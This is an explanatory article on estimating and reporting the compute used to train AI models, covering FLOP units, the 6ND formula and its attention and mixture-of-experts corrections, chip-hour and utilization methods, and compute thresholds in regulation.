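# Estimating and Reporting the Compute Used to Train and Run AI Models

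## What a compute figure measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Inference compute is the number used to run the model afterwards. Training the largest recent models took more than 10²⁵ operations. People outside the laboratories care about training compute because models trained with more of it tend to perform better and because it tracks the cost of training fairly closely. The European Union's AI Act also places extra duties on companies whose models exceed a fixed amount of training compute.

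Developers often don't publish the figure. In 2025 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a public database of AI models, listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ operations. It took the number directly from the developer's announcement for only one of them, Inflection-2. It estimated most of the others from partial information and gave no number for some. Two people can also reach different totals for the same model without either making a mistake, because they chose to count different operations.

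### Models, passes and chips

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass runs the model on tokens to get a prediction. In training, a backward pass follows, which calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, so each token takes roughly three times as many operations in training as in a forward pass alone. Since a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb for training is six. Inference needs only the forward pass.

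Developers train models in stages. Pre-training is the first large run, on general data. Post-training covers the later stages that refine the model, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and an automatic or human judge scores them.

AI models are trained and run on specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. A GPU-hour is one chip occupied for one hour. Large runs use many chips at once. Google used 800 GPUs for an image-recognition system in 2016, according to Epoch AI, and Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100s for its Llama 3.1 405B language model in 2024. GPU-hours are a poor unit for comparing such runs because chips get faster. Nvidia's V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers,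 while its successor, the A100, can perform 312 trillion, about 2.5 times as many.

### Totals, speeds and the letter s

The unit for a total is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which means a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The unit for a speed is the FLOP/s, operations per second. They relate as distance does to speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis of how regulators use these numbers, give the example of one A100 running for a week:

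312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 604,800 s ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The spelling "FLOPs" is ambiguous. Some writers use it as the plural of FLOP, and others use it for "floating-point operations per second", which hardware makers usually write FLOPS. A reader who sees "312 teraFLOPs" beside a chip's name has to guess which is meant, and for the A100's week of work a wrong guess is off by a factor of 604,800, the number of seconds in a week. Heim and Koessler recommend writing FLOP for totals, with no s, but this is hard to do consistently. Epoch AI's list of large models uses FLOP throughout its table headings, yet gives one estimate as "8.4e24 FLOPs" (8.4 × 10²⁴). Context usually makes the meaning clear, but it may not when a document uses both quantities. The United States' Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set one reporting threshold for the total operations used to train a model and another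 for the operations per second of a computing cluster.

Older papers often use a third unit, the petaflop-day, which is the work done by a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one day. Like a kilowatt-hour, it measures a total, not a rate. One petaflop-day is exactly 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds), which Epoch AI rounds to 10²⁰. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore about 116,000 petaflop-days, or 100,000 with Epoch AI's rounding.

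- In petaflop-days: 10²⁵ ÷ (8.64 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 116,000. With the rounded value the answer is 100,000, about 14% too low.
- In chip-time at peak performance, meaning the highest speed that the maker specifies: 10²⁵ ÷ (3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 8.9 million A100-hours.
- On a cluster of 10,000 A100s: 8.9 million ÷ 10,000 = 890 hours, or 37 days.

A real cluster would take longer than 37 days because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how it fills in its database, puts the typical useful share of peak performance in large training runs at 30 to 50%. At those rates, the run takes 74 to 124 days and uses 18 to 30 million GPU-hours. Multiplying a developer's reported GPU-hours by the chip's peak speed, without adjusting for the useful share, overstates the training compute by a factor of two to three.

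### A scale of sizes

Epoch AI estimates that training the Transformer, the 2017 Google design from which today's language models descend, took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The first models above 10²³ FLOP in its records are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that DeepMind published the same year. Language models first passed that level two years later. Epoch AI labels all models above 10²³ FLOP "large-scale", though the label now covers models far from the frontier.

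| Training compute (FLOP) | Reference point | Time on 10,000 A100s at peak |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10¹⁸ | Transformer, 2017 | 2 seconds |
| 10²³ | Epoch AI's "large-scale" line; AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero pass it in 2017 | 9 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Line in the EU's AI Act | 37 days |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023), estimate | 78 days |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024), estimate | 141 days |
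| 10²⁶ | Line in the revoked US order | 1 year |
| 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Grok-3 (xAI, 2025), estimate | 4.7 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 (xAI, 2025), estimate | 5 years |

Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its successor, Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's online summary of findings in September 2026, more than a year after the model came out.

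The true record is probably higher. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). On that trend, a record-setting model a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷. Either nobody has trained such a model or, more likely, the companies that came close have disclosed too little for anyone to publish a firm estimate. Individual models can depart from the trend. For example, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5.

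### Three choices behind every figure

A compute figure depends on which activities are included, which operations are counted, and whether the total is counted, measured or inferred. People often report the figure without stating these choices.

The choice of which activities to count can change the total the most. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's compute to its prediction error, describe pre-training compute, so in their view adding anything else has no empirical basis. They also point out that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of pre-training compute (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model at about 200%), and that other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so its compute would have to be recounted endlessly. A recital to the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede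 its articles, also counts activities intended to enhance the model before deployment, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Epoch AI's database includes in its main figure the compute of any pre-trained model used as a component of the new one, and lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

The weakest argument for counting only pre-training is that the other stages add a small percentage of compute. That was observed in models up to 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. The argument from scaling laws does not depend on those percentages, but it is about what predicts performance, so it does not justify leaving out the other stages when someone wants to know how much computing a model took.

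Even a count that covers every training stage leaves out the earlier experiments, failed runs and discarded versions. Development compute includes these along with the final run, and counting it can change which of two models used more compute. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks it likely that GPT-5 used more once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

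The way operations are counted can double or halve a compute figure. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Chips usually perform both as a single instruction, so some profilers (programs that tally a model's operations) count them as one. Chip makers count them as two when they state peak performance, and Epoch AI does the same so that both sides of a calculation use the same convention. Under this convention, 5 × 10²⁴ "multiply-adds" equal 10²⁵ FLOP.

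Epoch AI gives every operation the same weight regardless of precision, the number of bits that the chip uses for each number. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers is less work for a chip than multiplying two 32-bit numbers, so it could arguably count for less. For older models that used whole-number arithmetic, Epoch AI reports whole-number operations instead of floating-point ones. Heim and Koessler likewise prefer the general term "operations", in case future training moves away from floating-point formats.

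The remaining choice is what evidence to base the figure on. Someone who knows the model's design and the amount of training data can count the operations directly. Epoch AI prefers this method because it doesn't require guessing how much of the chips' capacity was used. Someone who knows which chips ran, and for how long, can convert that chip-time into operations. Everyone else has to infer the total from indirect evidence, such as the cost of training or the model's scores on standard tests. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, a chart built on Epoch AI's data, colours its points by whether the developer reported the figure or Epoch AI estimated it, a distinction most charts of this kind omit.

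Inference from indirect signs can go some way wrong. When Epoch AI tried out its test-score method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its 90% interval for the error reached a factor of 5. GPT-4.5 shows how far two kinds of evidence can diverge. Test scores led Epoch AI to 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For a separate estimate of the model's cost, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s and a run of between 90 and 165 days. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of peak, the two low ends together give

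40,000 × 90 × 86,400 s × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

which is already twice the figure from test scores, and the two high ends give 5.7 × 10²⁶. The cluster may have done other work during those months, so the hardware figure could be too high. It is also quite possible that the test scores understate the total. Public evidence does not settle it.

The number of digits in a published figure does not show how reliable it is. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* lists Grok-3 at 4.64 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but according to the accompanying note, this is an estimate based on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100s and on what xAI said about the model's predecessor.

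### Who uses the number, and how exact it has to be

Developers need the figure before a run begins. A frontier run can occupy tens of thousands of chips, and Heim and Koessler note that companies have a strong incentive to estimate its compute in advance so that they can plan budgets and allocate hardware. If the estimate is 20% too low, the cluster stays busy 25% longer than planned, delaying other projects that need it. Developers can also make the most exact estimates, since they know the design and the token count and can check both against the cluster's logs.

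A regulator applying a compute threshold needs to know only whether a model falls above or below it, so a rough figure is enough for most models, and sometimes no figure is needed. In 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", as Willison (2025) recorded on his blog. This placed the model below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP without disclosing its compute. Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the model, inferred from Anthropic's remarks about cost.

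The issues discussed above start to matter when a model's compute is close to a threshold. Epoch AI listed 33 models over 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it believed were under but could not confidently rule out. Heim and Koessler argue that the exact method of measurement is not critical, because the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That seems right for a regulator deciding roughly where to set a threshold. But the method matters more to a company whose pre-training run came to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, since whether it has to notify the European Commission may depend on whether fine-tuning and synthetic data count.

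Outside trackers such as Epoch AI can tolerate the largest errors, because they mostly study growth over many years and many powers of ten. Epoch AI grades its records by 90% confidence intervals: "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. If compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 3 shifts a model by about eight months on the trend line, and a factor of 10 shifts it by about 17. Errors of this size matter little to a long trend, but they are too large for comparing models with similar estimates. Epoch AI's list has GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10²⁵, both inferred from test scores, and these estimates are too close to show which model took more compute to train.

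## Counting operations from model size and training tokens

Anyone who knows how many parameters a language model has, and how many tokens it processed in training, can estimate its training compute with one multiplication:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) to study how a model's prediction error falls as the model, its data and its compute grow. The formula is usually accurate to within several percent for a large model that uses all its parameters on every token and reads fairly short stretches of text. Outside those conditions it can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

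### Where the 6 comes from

Most of the arithmetic in each layer of a language model is multiplying a list of numbers by a table of parameters. If 1,000 numbers go in and 1,000 come out, the table holds one million parameters. The chip uses each parameter in one multiply-add, which counts as two operations, so a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters.

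The backward pass calculates two things for each layer. It works out how the prediction error would change if each parameter changed. It also works out how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, because the layer below needs that for its own calculation. Each of these takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass, according to Epoch AI. Per token, that gives:

- Forward pass: 2N
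- Backward pass, for the parameters: 2N
- Backward pass, for the inputs: 2N
- Total: 6N

The first layer is a small exception. It has no layer below it, so its backward pass takes only as many operations as its forward pass. The formula also leaves out the parameter update. Developers update the parameters once per batch of text, and a batch in the standard runs of Kaplan and colleagues held 524,288 tokens, so the update adds very few operations per token. With very small batches it adds a significant number, and Epoch AI then puts the ratio of backward to forward operations at three to one.

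### Which parameters to count

Not every parameter takes part in a multiplication. The input embedding is a table that the model uses to turn each token into a list of numbers, and looking up a row takes no arithmetic. The output projection, which turns the model's result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, does take a full multiplication. N should therefore include the output projection and leave out the input embedding. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts parameters this way. If a model uses a single table for both jobs, N should include it once.

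Kaplan and colleagues left both tables out of their count. This hardly matters for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) shows that the count falls 93.5% short for a model with 5.2 million parameters, because the vocabulary table makes up nearly the whole model. For a model with 0.9 billion parameters, it falls 8.4% short.

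Counting too many parameters is just as easy, for example by including embedding tables. The developers of the 2017 Transformer trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With all 210 million parameters, the formula gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸, which is 36% too high. Leaving out the 62 million in embedding tables gives 6.7 × 10¹⁸, about 4% below the detailed count.

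### A dense model: Llama 3.1 405B

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta also reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. Some sources round the token count. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), for example, lists 15 trillion, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵, about 4% less.

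The match with Meta's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers often calculate their published numbers with the same formula. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists parameters, tokens and FLOP for several older model families. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 325 billion training tokens, it gives 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP, which is exactly 6 × 280 billion × 325 billion. The figures for GPT-3 and PaLM also match the formula to within about 1%.

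Chip-time gives a more independent check. The *Comprehensive Overview* lists 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. At their peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s each, those chips could have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The formula's result is 35% of that, within the 30 to 50% range that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs.

### A mixture-of-experts model: DeepSeek-V3

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large set of alternative parameter blocks, called experts, and a small component called a gate selects a few of them for each token. The other experts are not used for that token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts the model's pre-training data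 at 14.8 trillion tokens.

- With active parameters: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- With total parameters: 6 × (671 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second figure is 18 times too high. It would put DeepSeek-V3 well above Llama 3.1 405B and at six times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, when the model's pre-training used about a third of the threshold.

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives the layer-by-layer parameter counts behind the gap between total and active parameters. A typical layer has 257 experts of 44 million parameters each, or 11.3 billion in total. For the model's active parameters to total 37 billion, only about nine experts per layer can be active. Attention, which every token goes through in each layer, has about 11.4 billion parameters across the model. That is under 2% of all parameters but about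 31% of the active ones.

Comparing the operation count with chip-time quickly reveals this mistake. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. To perform 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, each chip would have had to run at about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, six times the H100's peak on 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the peak, but the required rate is still three times higher than the chip can reach.

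An estimate can also be too high even when N is right. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), a study of the emissions from training 5,227 open models, multiplies its figures for mixture-of-experts models by 1.5. The evidence it cites is mostly that these models spend more time moving data between chips. In one comparison, for instance, each chip ran at 115 trillion FLOP/s instead of 160 trillion. This is a reason to expect a longer run that uses more electricity, but not 50% more arithmetic, so an operation count should not include the correction.

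### Attention and long contexts

The formula leaves out part of the work in attention because that part involves no parameters. In attention, each token draws information from the other tokens in its context, the stretch of text that the model can see at once. The number of operations depends on the context length, T, and the model's width, d, which is how many numbers a layer holds for each token. To process one token, the chip compares it with each of the T tokens in the context. Each comparison multiplies d pairs of numbers and adds the results, which takes 2d operations. The chip then computes a weighted average of the T tokens' values, which takes another 2d operations for each of those tokens. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast chips can run language models, lists both calculations separately for Llama 3.

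That makes 4Td operations per layer in the forward pass and three times as many in training. With L layers:

operations per training token ≈ 6N + 12 × L × d × T

Both *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) use this version. Kaplan and colleagues use an attention term half as large, probably because each token in a language model can attend only to the tokens before it, which on average make up half the context. Software halves the attention work only if it skips the later tokens, rather than calculating attention to them and then discarding the results.

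In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, N is 12 × L × d², so the ratio of the attention term to the parameter term is T ÷ 6d. This ratio doubles when the context length doubles and halves when the width doubles.

| Context (tokens) | One-twelfth of the context | Attention adds, width 1,600 | Attention adds, width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 85 | 11% | 1% |
| 8,192 | 683 | 85% | 8% |
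| 32,768 | 2,731 | 341% | 33% |
| 131,072 | 10,923 | 1,365% | 133% |

A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion parameters. When it is trained on contexts of 32,768 tokens, 6ND gives less than a quarter of its training compute.

Kaplan and colleagues stated that the attention term can safely be ignored when the width is greater than one-twelfth of the context. At exactly one-twelfth, however, the term equals 2N, the rest of the forward pass, so the width has to be many times greater than this threshold. They noted that this was true of the models they mainly studied, which had contexts of 1,024 tokens.

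The same condition appears in a different form in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should calculate training compute under the AI Act. The draft text of 18 July 2025 gives C ≈ 6PD for some "dense large" models, where P is the total number of parameters. Footnote 13 defines "large" as having significantly more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, whereas Kaplan and colleagues compared the context with the width.

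This is probably a copying error. The footnote cites a footnote 16 for support, but the notes end at 14, which is the reference to Kaplan. As written, the test excludes nothing. With a context of one million tokens, a model would need significantly more than 83,000 parameters to pass, and even tiny language models have millions. Kaplan's version would require a width far above 83,000, which is already about five times the width of the wider model in the table.

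A company that followed the footnote literally could use 6PD for any context length. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 32,768-token contexts, this would underestimate the operation count by a factor of more than four, far outside the 30% error margin that the European Commission allows. Under the guidelines, companies may use any method that meets this margin, so it is sensible to add the attention term and to check the wording of the guidelines in force.

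For most large models, the error from leaving out this attention work is smaller than the table shows. Developers often put several short documents into one context and stop tokens from attending across the boundaries between them, so T is the length of the document. The Beam developers did this and found that the attention work they had left out was about 2% of the total in pre-training. They also left it out for a later stage with 32,000-token contexts, where its share is probably larger.

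When context lengths vary, the attention term must be calculated for each stage and weighted by that stage's share of tokens. Suppose a model 16,384 wide is trained with 95% of its tokens in contexts of 8,192 and 5% in contexts of 131,072. Attention then adds 0.95 × 8.3% + 0.05 × 133%, or about 15%, and nearly half of that comes from the 5% of tokens in the longer contexts.

### Images and diffusion models

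Almost the same formula works for an image model built like a language model, if D counts pieces of images. A vision transformer cuts each image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 patches gives 196 tokens, and the model adds one more to summarise the image. A model with 12 layers of width 768 has about 85 million parameters, so training on one image takes 6 × 85 million × 197 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Wang and colleagues' formula also counts attention and the step that converts patches to numbers, and gives 1.05 × 10¹¹. Training on one million images, 100 times over, takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

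Models that learn to match images with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP, have one network for images and another for text. Wang and colleagues add 10% to the image network's count to cover the text network, a rough shortcut that is inaccurate when the text network is large. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) tests methods for predicting the performance of large models from small ones, and it varies the widths of the two networks separately between 32 and 512. One of the methods it tested relied on C ≈ 6ND and failed to predict the best model size for CLIP-style models, though it worked for language models.

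Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Each training example normally involves only one of those steps, so Wang and colleagues count the multiply-adds in one step and multiply by the number of images, the number of epochs (complete passes through the data) and 6. The 6 is 3 for the forward and backward passes times 2 for the operations in a multiply-add. Using FLOP in this formula instead of multiply-adds doubles the answer.

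Many image models use convolutions, in which a small filter slides across the picture. The filter uses the same parameters at every position, so 2N greatly understates the work, and the operations have to be counted from the size of the output. One of Epoch AI's worked examples has a 400 × 400 image with five channels and 16 filters of size 5 × 5 × 5 that move two pixels at a time. The output has 200 × 200 × 16 = 640,000 numbers, and each takes 125 multiply-adds, or 250 FLOP, for a total of 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI gives 1.024 × 10¹², which is 6,400 times too high, because the example's formula squares the image's height and width instead of multiplying them by the filter's height and width. The table on the same page has the correct formula. The correction reduces the training compute of the whole example network from 7.9 × 10¹⁸ to about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

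### Automatic counters

Software called a profiler can count the operations, which for an unusual design is often easier than working through the layers by hand. Epoch AI warns that profilers can be very inaccurate because they may skip operations their makers never implemented. It also helps to know whether a tool measured the operations or calculated them. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of tools for measuring AI hardware performance, does both. For runs on Google's TPUs, it adds up operation counts that the system recorded during the run. For GPU runs, it estimates the count from a description of the model, using active parameters if they are listed and total parameters if not. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, leaving out the active parameters could make the estimate 18 times too high.

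An operation count that covers only the forward pass needs to be multiplied by three to account for the backward pass. For its CLIP-style models, *ScAn-Bench* describes measuring the forward pass and multiplying by the number of training samples, with no factor for the backward pass. If that is the whole calculation, those totals are too low by a factor of three. The paper's formula for language models does include the factor.

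The opposite mistake is to count the backward pass twice. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) adapts a formula from Nvidia in which one part of each layer uses 18 × width × inner width operations per token. That part has three tables of width × inner width parameters, so the formula counts six operations per parameter, which already covers both the forward and backward passes. The paper then multiplies by four for training, giving 24 operations per parameter per token instead of 6.

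### Mistakes in the inputs

Most of the remaining errors make two estimates of the same run differ by a recognisable factor. Counting a multiply-add as one operation instead of two halves the result, so a factor of almost exactly two suggests that the sources count multiply-adds differently.

Leaving out epochs, or repeated passes through the dataset, can cause a much larger error. D is the number of tokens that the model processed, but a developer may report only the size of the dataset. One model in the European Commission's examples has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs. It therefore processed about 10 trillion tokens, which took 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting only one epoch would give 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses as a sign of a general-purpose model. A dataset that is unusually small for the size of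 the model may mean that the developer used multiple epochs.

The number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats, can often be calculated from the training settings. In their standard runs, Kaplan and colleagues used 250,000 steps of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, which comes to 1.3 × 10¹¹ tokens. Their training set had about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ tokens, so each run went through it roughly six times.

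Calculating D as steps times batch size times sequence length can count padding, the blank tokens added to short texts so that every sequence in a batch has the same length. If the real texts average 600 tokens in sequences of 1,024, the result is about 1.7 times the number of tokens the model learned from. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the average sequence length. But the chips usually process the padding too, so an estimate of the operations performed should include it and state that it does.

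Recomputation can make a hardware count up to a third higher than the formula's count. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and have the chips recalculate them when needed. Recalculating everything adds one more forward pass, which raises the count from 6N to 8N operations per token. The formula ignores these extra operations, as did the Beam developers, and the Commission's guidelines do not require companies to count them. Hardware counters record every operation, including the repeated ones, so *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) treats formula-based counts as the steadier measure of training progress. Both numbers can be right even when the hardware count is 33% above 6ND.

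## Estimating compute from chips, hours and utilization

Someone who knows nothing about a model's design can still estimate its training compute from the machines that trained it. The estimate multiplies four numbers:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Developers often publish the number of chips and the hours they ran as a single figure, in chip-hours or chip-days. Peak FLOP/s comes from the chip maker's data sheet. Utilization is the fraction of that peak that the chips delivered, and outsiders usually have to guess it.

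Epoch AI works through the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 days of V100 time. Epoch AI uses the V100's 16-bit peak and assumes a utilization of 30%:

2,500 × 86,400 s × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the chip-days and the type of chip, so Epoch AI inferred the 16-bit format from the date and the size of the company. A wrong guess about the format matters because an H100's peak, for example, is twice as high on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

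A chip's measured top speed can also differ from the peak on its data sheet. *LLMQ* (2025), which presents a system for training models on consumer graphics cards, reports that Nvidia's L40S reached about 270 trillion FLOP/s when multiplying two large matrices, three quarters of the advertised 362 trillion. The cheaper 5060 Ti reached 108% of its advertised peak. These gaps don't matter if utilization was measured against the same data sheet, but they cause errors when an estimator applies a utilization figure from one type of chip to another.

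### Clusters that change during the run

The formula assumes a fixed number of identical chips. If the cluster grew during the run or mixed chip types, the estimator has to apply the formula to each type in each period and add the results. Epoch AI believes developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run, so clusters may grow during training more often than announcements suggest.

Suppose a developer trains for 60 days on 10,000 A100s, and 10,000 H100s join for the last 30 days, all at 40% utilization:

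- A100s: 10,000 × 60 × 86,400 s × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- H100s: 10,000 × 30 × 86,400 s × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Total: about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An outsider who saw the final cluster and assumed it was 20,000 H100s running for 60 days would estimate 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about two and a half times the true figure. Using the same utilization for the A100s and H100s is also generous. Chips training one model together have to stay in step, and Meta found that a single slow machine could slow down thousands of GPUs, so H100s paired with A100s would probably spend part of their time waiting.

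An estimate based on total chip-hours does not require the training schedule. The number of A100s available to train ALLaM, a family of Arabic and English models, varied between 128 and 1,024, so cluster size and dates would not give a reliable estimate. But *ALLaM* (2024) also reports a total of 5 million GPU-hours and a speed of 135 to 167 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. Multiplying these gives 2.4 to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the whole family, but does not show how much went into each model.

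### Three measurements called utilization

Monitoring tools report "GPU utilization", the share of time in which the chip was running something. A chip waiting for data from memory still counts as busy. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* points out that this figure can stay high while the rate of useful arithmetic falls, so it doesn't belong in the formula. If a dashboard shows 95% for a run that delivers 35% of peak, using the 95% makes the estimate 2.7 times too high.

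Hardware FLOP utilization is the number of operations the chips performed divided by the number they could have performed at peak. The operations performed include repeated work such as recomputation.

Model FLOP utilization, usually shortened to MFU, includes only the operations that the model's design requires:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s)

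The distinction between hardware utilization and MFU comes from Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a large language model. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modelling AI hardware, cites the paper's results, in which Google's 6,144 TPUs ran at 57.8% hardware utilization but only 46.2% MFU. It attributes the gap to recomputation and to the overhead of combining results across two groups of chips. Recomputation probably accounts for nearly all of the gap, since time lost to communication lowers both figures in the same proportion. Hardware utilization was 25% higher than MFU, which is less than the third that full recomputation would add.

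For PaLM, multiplying the chips' peak output by 57.8% gives the number of operations they performed, while multiplying it by 46.2% gives a number comparable with 6ND. Anyone who reports a hardware estimate should state which of the two it is.

MFU figures may also use different operation counts. Nvidia's benchmarking guide for Llama 3.1 405B uses 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. That is 2.65 × 10¹² per token, 9% more than 6N, and the difference matches the extra work in attention at that length. The developers of the Beam model leave attention out of their count. *Innata-0* (2026) gives a video model's MFU as 25.3% when counting only the main network's operations and 31.0% when also counting those of a second, frozen network that compresses the video, although the chips did the same work in the same time.

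Counting errors can be much larger than this. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia compared the MFU reported by training software with an estimate from counters built into the chips. The estimate is the share of clock cycles in which a chip's matrix units are working, multiplied by the chip's actual clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. In controlled tests, it came within two percentage points of the calculated MFU. One mixture-of-experts job on 288 GPUs looked like one of the most efficient at the company, with a reported MFU of 54%, but the estimate from the counters was 26%. The reported figure was too high because the software had used the wrong formula for part of the model.

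### Why chips fall short of their peak

A chip can usually multiply numbers faster than its memory can supply them, and Epoch AI notes that processing speed has improved faster than memory speed. This gap most slows models that do little arithmetic on each piece of data. Recommendation models, for example, spend much of their time looking things up in large tables. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports a measured MFU of 1.43% for one such model on six Nvidia A800s. Epoch AI's older guide suggests 40% for networks other than large language models, and using that figure would overstate this model's compute by a factor of 28.

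Chips that share a model also have to exchange results, and this takes longer as their number grows. ByteDance built its MegaScale system to train on more than 10,000 GPUs, and utilization fell from 59.1% to 55.2% as the company added GPUs. *MegaScale* (2024) identifies communication as the main bottleneck. Letting the chips calculate while they exchange data raised utilization by 6.2 percentage points in a test on 256 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also reports lower utilization at larger scale, with 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384. It fell to 38% when Meta lengthened the contexts to 131,072 tokens. Meta's training speed varied by 1 to 2% over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat.

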